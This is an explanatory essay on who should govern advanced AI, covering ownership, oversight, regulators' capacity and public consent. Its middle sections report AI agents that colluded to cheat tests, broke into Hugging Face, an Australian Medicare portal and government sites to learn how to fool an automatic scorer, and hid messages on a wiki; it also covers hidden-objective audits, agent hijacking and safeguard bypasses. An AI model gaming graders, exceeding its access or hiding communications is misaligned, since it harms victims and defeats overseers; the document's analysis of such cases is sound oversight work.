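Opponents of state ownership point out that governments already have armies, police, prisons and tax offices. A private developer can refuse a government's request and defend the refusal in court, while a state laboratory normally has to obey. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that, in the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, a federal judge called the Pentagon's treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

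The same dispute shows that one company's refusal may do little to protect citizens unless its competitors also refuse or the law forbids the use. OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon allows use for "all lawful purposes". According to Reason, the deal forbids use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

A government determined to seize a private developer could probably do so, but it would have to act in public, against owners and employees who had reason to object, and judges and legislators would have some warning. A president who already controlled a state laboratory could misuse its models through a secret order. Private ownership can therefore give other institutions time to respond, even if it cannot stop a government by itself.

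### One project or several

With more developers, each has less power and none has sole control, but there are also more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With four projects, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is 0.95^4, or about 81.5%, which leaves a risk of about 18.5%. To bring the total back down to 5%, each of the four would have to cut its own risk to about 1.3%.

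These figures are illustrative, and the result changes a lot if the projects' risks are linked. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may exist in all of them. If the flaw is the same everywhere, four projects are no more dangerous than one. Racing increases the total risk. If it raises each project's risk to 8%, the total for four is about 28%.

The comparison also has to include abuse of power. Suppose there is a 2% chance with four projects that somebody permanently seizes power, and that such a seizure would be as bad as a catastrophe. The last column shows how likely a seizure would have to be under a single project for four projects to be safer.

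| Assumption about accidents | Catastrophe risk with one project | Catastrophe risk with four | Four are safer if one project's risk of a seizure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 5% | 18.5% | 16% |
| Half of each project's risk is shared | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| All the risk is shared | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Independent risks, raised to 8% by racing | 5% | 28% | 26% |

Someone who thinks accidents would have a common cause should therefore worry more about a single project than someone who expects each developer to make its own mistakes.

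A single Western project might still have to race China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model. If that raised the single project's risk from 5% to 10%, the threshold in the first row would fall from 16% to 11%. Competition can also improve safety, because developers examine each other's systems and publish research to look responsible. With fewer projects, each would work more closely with the president. The paper's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good.

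Forethought's later plan for a joint project leans instead towards a monopoly, which could pause for months at a time during rapid progress. The plan contradicts the earlier paper less than it seems to, because it puts several governments in charge and still lists concentrated power as one of the main concerns about such a project compared with well-regulated private companies.

Trustworthy AI systems might also protect people from dangerous ones. *The polarity problem draft* considers a world in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Ten independent AGIs would then have a 65% chance of including at least one aligned system, but they would almost certainly include several misaligned ones too. More projects would help in that world only if defence is easier than attack.

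If the only aim is to prevent abuse of power, these arguments favour several private developers under a government that can inspect and stop them but does not own them. A consortium is the next best choice, if no member can act alone, and a national project is the most dangerous. The order would change if one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals could no longer check it. Only its government could then do so, and a consortium would be safer than either the company or the government alone.

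### Checks and their record

Countries have long divided powers among legislatures, courts and executives. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the idea to AI, with the people, the state, companies and AI systems all checking one another. The scheme is conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy. An AI system is also a doubtful check on a developer that can retrain it. A simpler division would let a company train a model, a regulator halt it and a court review both. The ruling for Anthropic shows that courts can already restrain officials, but that ruling took weeks, and a coup might take hours. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have a government project prepare for an attempt to seize power from within.

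Requiring several parties' consent to use the strongest models would stop abuse faster, because no one could use the models until those parties agreed. Suppose six of nine key-holders must approve, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. The chance that at least six would join is about one in 16,000. If one president could pressure most of them, the protection would largely disappear. Similarly, at least three of seven designated people must take part before anyone can use the master key to the internet's address system. American nuclear launch crews also need two officers to act, but the president alone can give the order, so that rule does not protect against a reckless president. No frontier developer has announced that it needs outsiders' consent to use its best model internally.

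Companies have gone further with published rules for model behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers might refuse an unlawful order. But it does not cover some of the company's specialised models. Cotra would require developers to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and would have outsiders check that nobody had secretly trained them otherwise. Such models would be little help against a government that could rewrite the law. *Reason* argues that developers should build respect for individual liberty into models, because it trusts neither companies nor governments to protect people's rights indefinitely.

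Whether outsiders can catch a model's hidden loyalty depends on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the auditors knew a secret objective existed, and nobody tried to obstruct them.

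Courts and legislatures could see what leaders had asked a model to do if they had access to its logs. Judges can order companies to hand over such records, as a federal court did in a copyright case when it ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. That order reduced customers' privacy and did not cover the company's own use of its models. Secret oversight can fail. A special American court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of telephone records, which the public learned about only when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. An appeals court later ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. People reviewing logs of how officials and executives use AI would need to be independent of both groups and able to publish at least some of their findings.

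Competition between developers is the longest-standing check on power in AI, and it already stops any one company from dictating who gets a capable model. But it would not restrain a company that kept its best model private. Cotra proposes requiring developers to sell any model they use internally. A model that could break into power grids would have to be sold only to vetted buyers, and a government that chose the buyers could favour its friends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not spread through a whole army. A single project could instead license its model to competing firms, but Forethought points out that the project's leaders could later cancel those licences, whereas they could not shut down an independent competitor.

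## Whether public bodies or companies are competent and fast enough

Critics of government doubt that officials understand frontier models well enough to supervise them, and expect any rule to be out of date before it takes effect. Critics of the companies reply that in 2026 developers lost track of their own models, sometimes for months. One of these critics, Senator Elizabeth Warren, thinks technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, according to the Associated Press. The events of 2026 support both complaints.

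### Who noticed, and when

In four sets of incidents, AI agents entered other people's computer systems during testing or training. The table shows how long it took for anyone to find out. The dates for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Those for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. Those for Anthropic's breaches come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Görgen describes the intrusions into US government sites.

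| | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the authorities and the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | Hugging Face notified law enforcement and went public on 16 July, 3 days after the peak ended; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, after 8 days | Reports by OpenAI and outside investigators; inquiries by state attorneys general |
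| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August (54 days) | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September (83 days); the public learned on 24 September (97 days) | A government taskforce and review; a bill planned for 2027 |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself | The public learned on 30 July, at least 91 days after the first | Anthropic suspended some tests and training |
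| US Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission sites | Mid-2026 | Transluce, an independent laboratory | The public learned in late September, roughly three months later | OpenAI paused some training at about the same time |

Hugging Face caught the July intruders largely with its own AI, without knowing whose they were, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

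OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, 11 days before the main attack began, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A government inspector might also have misjudged the alert, but would have had no stake in finishing the test.

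In the Australian case, OpenAI and the government share the blame more evenly. The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to document what had happened, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. It then wrote to a mailbox that the agency used for tip-offs from the public, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the public announcement followed about five days later.

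Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The agency responsible, Services Australia, has also been slow to report breaches. An audit found that in 117 of 165 data breaches it took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator after learning of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). OpenAI took less time, 29 days, but it was withholding the news from the victim, which could have fixed the vulnerability.

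The harm in Australia was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had reached patients' records or left itself a way back in.

Outsiders kept finding things that OpenAI had not disclosed. A group called the Nightingale collective identified at least 12 more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator of the wiki had spotted the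 messages in June and begun deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages.

This wider activity was less serious than the break-ins. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says it did not amount to hacking, though one expert thought the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki counted as hacking. Still, a wiki moderator with no access to OpenAI's logs noticed the agents before the company told anyone about them.

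Defenders of the companies can point out that no regulator found any of these breaches either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched records of billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reported its models' breaches itself. A company that expected a fine for every admission might search less thoroughly, so a reporting law has to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

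### What METR's investigation could establish

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) notes redactions in the text and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

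The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had helped one another to cheat on a test and that 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already fake answers, and that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. This corrected OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July that the models broke in to get the answers. A developer that believed that statement might have hidden the answers better and left the real incentive in place.

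The investigators could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or whether the company's planned repairs would be enough. Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and that almost all the data came from 7–13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Axios reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud on 19 July. The investigators had no mandate to examine any of this, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

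In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). But the outside investigation could not have happened without OpenAI's consent, and six days of work produced a more accurate explanation than the company's first one. This supports using outside investigators but gives little reason to let the company set their terms.

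METR has since called for investigations into root causes, to determine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies addressed it (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI itself reported that, in some runs, models had been rewarded for results they reached by unintended methods. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would follow a narrower one to establish basic facts.

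The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, works in much the same way. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a full report after one to two years. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone. Because it is separate from the agency that certifies aircraft, it can criticise that agency too. An AI version would need a budget and legal access. Its full reports would often concern models that developers had already replaced, but they could still explain faults in training methods that the next models shared.

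### What the government's testers have

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public office that tests, or can test, frontier models. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and the offices may have grown since.

| | Staff and money | Legal access to models | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | None without the developer's agreement | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
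| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A small team in a federal standards agency; $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None without the developer's agreement | Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic; published evaluations of Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, only some of whom work on frontier models; about €9 million for outside technical help | Can demand documents and evaluate a model | Could not enforce its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026 |

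The British institute's yearly budget would cover less than a day of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. The institute is stronger than this comparison suggests, because examining a model costs far less than building one and the institute can also use government supercomputers. But the office with the most testing experience has no right to enter a laboratory, and the office with the clearest legal powers has only just begun to use them.

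Government testers have found faults that a developer missed. In July 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and discovered two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described the case publicly that September.

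The British institute has done similar work on safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The experts defeated both sets of safeguards, but the figures gave the public a measure of progress from someone other than the seller. In July 2026 OpenAI cited the institute's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, as evidence that such models could sustain long and complicated cyber operations.

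Public bodies can understand frontier AI well enough to do useful work if they have a small team of well-paid specialists and a cooperative developer. Such a team would probably not have caught the July attack, though, because it usually tests a particular model for a limited time and does not watch what thousands of agents do during the company's own experiments. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to see that. However, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models did what they did, a problem that companies' own staff also face.

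### Seven weeks and five years

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests. The top model on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. At one change every seven weeks, the top model would change about 39 times in that period.

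The Commission's first draft had no special rules for general-purpose models because it came out 19 months before ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations. Had the Act passed quickly in its original form, it would have had no special rules for the models that now matter most. California's SB 53 moved faster, taking effect just under a year after it was introduced, but it requires much less of developers and followed an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

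Turnover on the index is also a poor measure of how fast a law goes out of date, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and a duty to report break-ins applies to both. Rules that name a particular test or a fixed amount of computing power go out of date quickly, but rules about who must report, keep logs or admit an inspector can last for decades.

Testing has to keep pace with new models more closely than legislation does. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the median leader's time at the top. If every developer had to wait the same 30 days, models would come out in the same order, but customers would get each one a month later. The workload looks manageable, because the British institute tested more than 30 models in about two years, while the lead changed 17 times in a slightly longer period. The workload would be much heavier if officials also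 had to inspect internal models and repeat their tests after every update.

### Ways to close the gap, and their costs

Legislatures can save time by setting the aim of a law and leaving the details to an agency. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the most demanding rules, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. But this leaves important choices to unelected officials, often with lobbyists paying closer attention than voters. American agencies would be slower, because they usually have to publish a draft and consider comments first. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a developer could delay an ambitious rule by challenging it in court.

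Emergency powers are faster. The Fable 5 directive took a model offline within hours, although officials explained the rushed decision badly. Governments also cannot use these powers until somebody reports the emergency. Australia could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agent in June, because it did not hear of the breach for 83 days.

Compulsory reporting would shorten part of that delay. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from the day OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, so a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. It would have to define an incident broadly enough to include such breaches. California's SB 53 might not have covered this one, since most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. But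 under a broad definition, an office could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook a serious one, as Services Australia nearly did with a single email.

An Australian government review made 18 recommendations, including a new crime for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*). The government has accepted the review in full. Developers would have to report incidents immediately, and a new regulator could evaluate models independently and impose penalties (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which currently decide for themselves what to disclose, have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents.

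A legal right of access would let inspectors read logs without being invited. But developers would have to trust more people with their secrets, and one inspector's stolen password could expose several companies at once. Access is also of little use to an office without staff who can interpret what it receives. The roundup by Lau and colleagues mentions a business group, the Leadership Now Project, that wants compulsory incident reports and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Both measures would require staff with that expertise.

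To hire AI experts, governments would have to pay much more than they usually do. The ordinary American federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, while a leading researcher at a developer can earn millions. Hiring 200 experts at $1 million each would cost $200 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in two days. The obstacle is more political than financial, since each expert would earn more than twice as much as the US president. Congress has made exceptions before, such as letting the Securities and Exchange Commission pay its staff on a separate, higher scale.

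Borrowing experts is quicker than hiring them. An American law allows federal agencies to take staff on loan from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. It doesn't cover employees of for-profit companies, who know the newest systems best. A special scheme could include them, but an engineer who still owned OpenAI shares and expected to return there would have a conflict of interest when inspecting either OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic. Requiring people to sell their shares and wait before going back would reduce that conflict, but fewer people would volunteer.

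Some campaigners want to slow AI development to a pace that Congress can match. Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give lawmakers time to write good legislation. A pause would make their task easier, but Congress might also feel less urgency once the models had stopped improving. Nobody could tell the companies, or the people hoping to benefit from future models, how long the pause would last.

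## Who has consented, and what the public wants

A developer or a government agency could be honest, careful and fast and still have no right to make decisions about AGI that everyone else must live with. Political philosophers call this right legitimacy, and three tests cover much of what they think it requires: the people who live under an authority should have authorised it, they should be able to remove or correct it, and it should give its reasons in public.

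Few people have ever personally consented to their government. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep has agreed to obey the captain because he could jump into the sea. People who never asked for AGI could not easily escape its effects on the economy or on war either. If consent is always partly a fiction, the power to remove a bad ruler matters more.

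| | Who authorised it? | Who can remove or correct it? | Are its reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Shareholders, a trust or a foundation | Whoever chose it; courts and regulators, if the company breaks the law | Only if the law requires it or the company chooses |
| Elected government | Its citizens | Its citizens, at elections; courts, if it breaks the law | Usually, except for secret orders |
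| Appointed regulator | The legislature that created it | The legislature and the courts | Yes, if the law makes it publish them |
| International body | Member governments, elected or not | Member governments | It depends on the treaty |

Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody needs a vote to start a business, and that customers consent when they pay for a model. That is a good answer for customers, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that by warning of catastrophe, AI executives have made themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that nobody gave them. Independent scientists such as Hinton share these warnings, which may be correct, but being right about a danger does not give someone the authority to manage it. OpenAI has a little public authorisation, because the two attorneys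 general who set conditions on its restructuring are elected.

An elected government does best on these tests, but only with its own citizens. Australians had no vote for OpenAI's board or for the American officials who might have supervised it before its agent entered their Medicare portal. Foreigners may also prefer a different supervisor. In a survey of 25 countries, people had the most confidence in the European Union to manage AI responsibly, with roughly half trusting it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Which major power can best control future of AI?*

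Elections are also a slow way to correct a mistake. Americans elect a new House every two years, which is soon enough to replace a weak reporting law but may be too late to reverse a seizure of power.

### Regulation by whom?

Surveys can show which arrangements people might accept, although they cannot authorise anyone to govern. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of US adults released on 30 September, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

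Americans don't have much faith in politicians either. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

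For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who gave a more definite answer, over half chose one of the two partnerships. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

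The researchers treat people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion. The answer could also mean that people considered every institution on the list and trusted none of them, which would fit the low trust in other polls.

Other surveys found different preferences. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies fourth. Fathom, an American nonprofit, found in its survey report *AI Governance* that people most trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure that AI has guardrails. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that Americans want companies and the government to share responsibility.

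These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys gave respondents different choices and covered different powers. Sargent and colleagues did not include scientific organisations as a choice. Someone could consistently want scientists to set the limits, companies to operate the models and the government to enforce the rules. Support for independent experts may also be fragile, since they have never had to block a product that millions of people wanted.

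In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best international evidence, a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features independently, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

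People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. They also preferred government to companies and international to national rules, but only by about a quarter as much, so people seem to care much less about who should be in charge than about what the rules are for.

Preferences for institutions also differed between countries. People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Most choices in each of Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa favoured international rules, while the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for an international inspectorate is therefore weakest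 in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement it would need most.

### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much respondents' answers depend on the alternative a pollster offers. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online on 10–11 June and had them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
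|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| No local data centre, or one with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Either 63% or 21% of voters chose a temporary ban, lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe, depending on the alternatives offered, so campaigners on both sides could truthfully cite a figure that suited them. Most of the ban's supporters evidently preferred it to having no rules but would rather have had standards.

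The description of each option also matters. In the question, mandatory standards would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, while "no regulation" would leave users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would object to the aims of the first option. A question that mentioned delayed medicines or higher prices might have produced a smaller majority.

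Support for a pause varies in the same way. Just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls were a year apart, but the extra options probably explain much of the difference.

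Fathom reports that support for coordinating AGI internationally dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would give up some control. Any real treaty would require the United States to do so, so the lower figure is the better guide to how a debate over ratification might go.

Some poll questions also leave out the institution that would take over. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. That opposition does not show whether they would accept a government building it.

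### What Americans voted on in November 2026

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Lau and colleagues concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

The question cannot support a mandate for any particular policy, because it combined AI with data centres and did not cover what voters wanted Congress to do about either. Voters can also call many issues major at once. In CBS News exit poll results (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue.

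The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Cato opposes most AI regulation, but it did not conduct the poll. NBC asked about the country's most important problem, but AI was not among the six possible answers listed in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The economy was chosen by 39%, but we can't tell from this how AI would have ranked.

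On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some measures were outright bans, while others capped a site's power use, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a period such as 180 days. More than half of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results reflect opinion in a few communities more than in the country as a whole.

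These voters were mostly deciding what could be built near their homes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Their reasons included the environment (28%), quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Attitudes to AI played some part, since people who thought AI would help society were more open to a local data centre, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

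The ballot measures are still a rare case in which the public has direct authority over part of the AI industry. A 25-megawatt cap would keep out the largest AI data centres. But a developer could build one in another town or another country, and no measure gave residents a say over what the models running there could do.

### Asking the public to write a model's rules

Companies have occasionally asked the public how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

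Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and they could add their own for others to vote on. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups, so that a large group could not outvote a smaller one. The researchers then rewrote these statements as instructions suitable for training.

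About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public placed more emphasis than Anthropic did on objective, balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test.

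The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company took a principle about disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 themselves, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI held a similar consultation in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge its models' answers. It changed some of its published rules as a result and declined to change others.

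These consultations improve the rules but give the public no authority over them. The company picks the questions, decides which answers to adopt, and can end the consultations. Participants also had no say over whether to build a more powerful model or who should control it.

A citizens' assembly can consider broader questions because its members hear from experts and debate before deciding. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss the EU's policy on AI, but they could only make recommendations. A legislature could give an assembly more weight by promising to vote on its proposals, though the members still could not claim the consent of the millions of people who didn't choose them.

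### The countries left out

Most of the world's people have no vote in the United States or China and no shares in an AI company. Görgen complained in October 2026 that the leading developers were asking the UN Security Council for rules while designing their own standards body in private, without the rest of the world. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that they were the only countries to have joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none.

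Barkett observes that the essays by Altman and Amodei present people in poor countries as beneficiaries of AGI, though those people had no part in deciding what the future should look like. A company could answer that poorer countries will gain more from cheap medicines and tutoring than from a seat on a committee. But people without a say cannot insist on the benefits they need most, or object when someone takes them away. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to Fable 5 because of an order from a government they could not vote out.

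Lundgren and Tallberg's survey partly supports the complaint, since people in Brazil, India and South Africa all preferred international rules. But Brazilians also slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, which suggests that critics of corporate power do not always represent public opinion in their own countries.

Opponents of a universal body reply that it would be too slow. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2019, on Russia's initiative, to draft a convention against cybercrime, and took five years to adopt it. Large groups of countries can move faster when they agree on the problem. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in it. The other common objection is that authoritarian states would help write the rules. Human rights groups warned, for example, that governments could use the cybercrime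 convention's surveillance powers against their critics.

Giving every country a vote would not give every person an equal voice either. The 97 least populous UN members form a majority in the General Assembly but have less than 5% of the world's people, and some members' governments never face a free election. These are reasons to doubt the authority of a one-country, one-vote body, but they do not justify leaving out Brazil, India and South Africa, which all hold competitive elections.

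The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a compromise. A board of 35 countries makes most of its decisions. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and others rotate among the world's regions. All members meet once a year to approve the budget and elect countries to the rotating seats. An AI agency could use the same structure to act between yearly meetings and still answer to countries without a frontier developer. The United States and China would probably insist on permanent seats, so the other members could criticise but not remove them.
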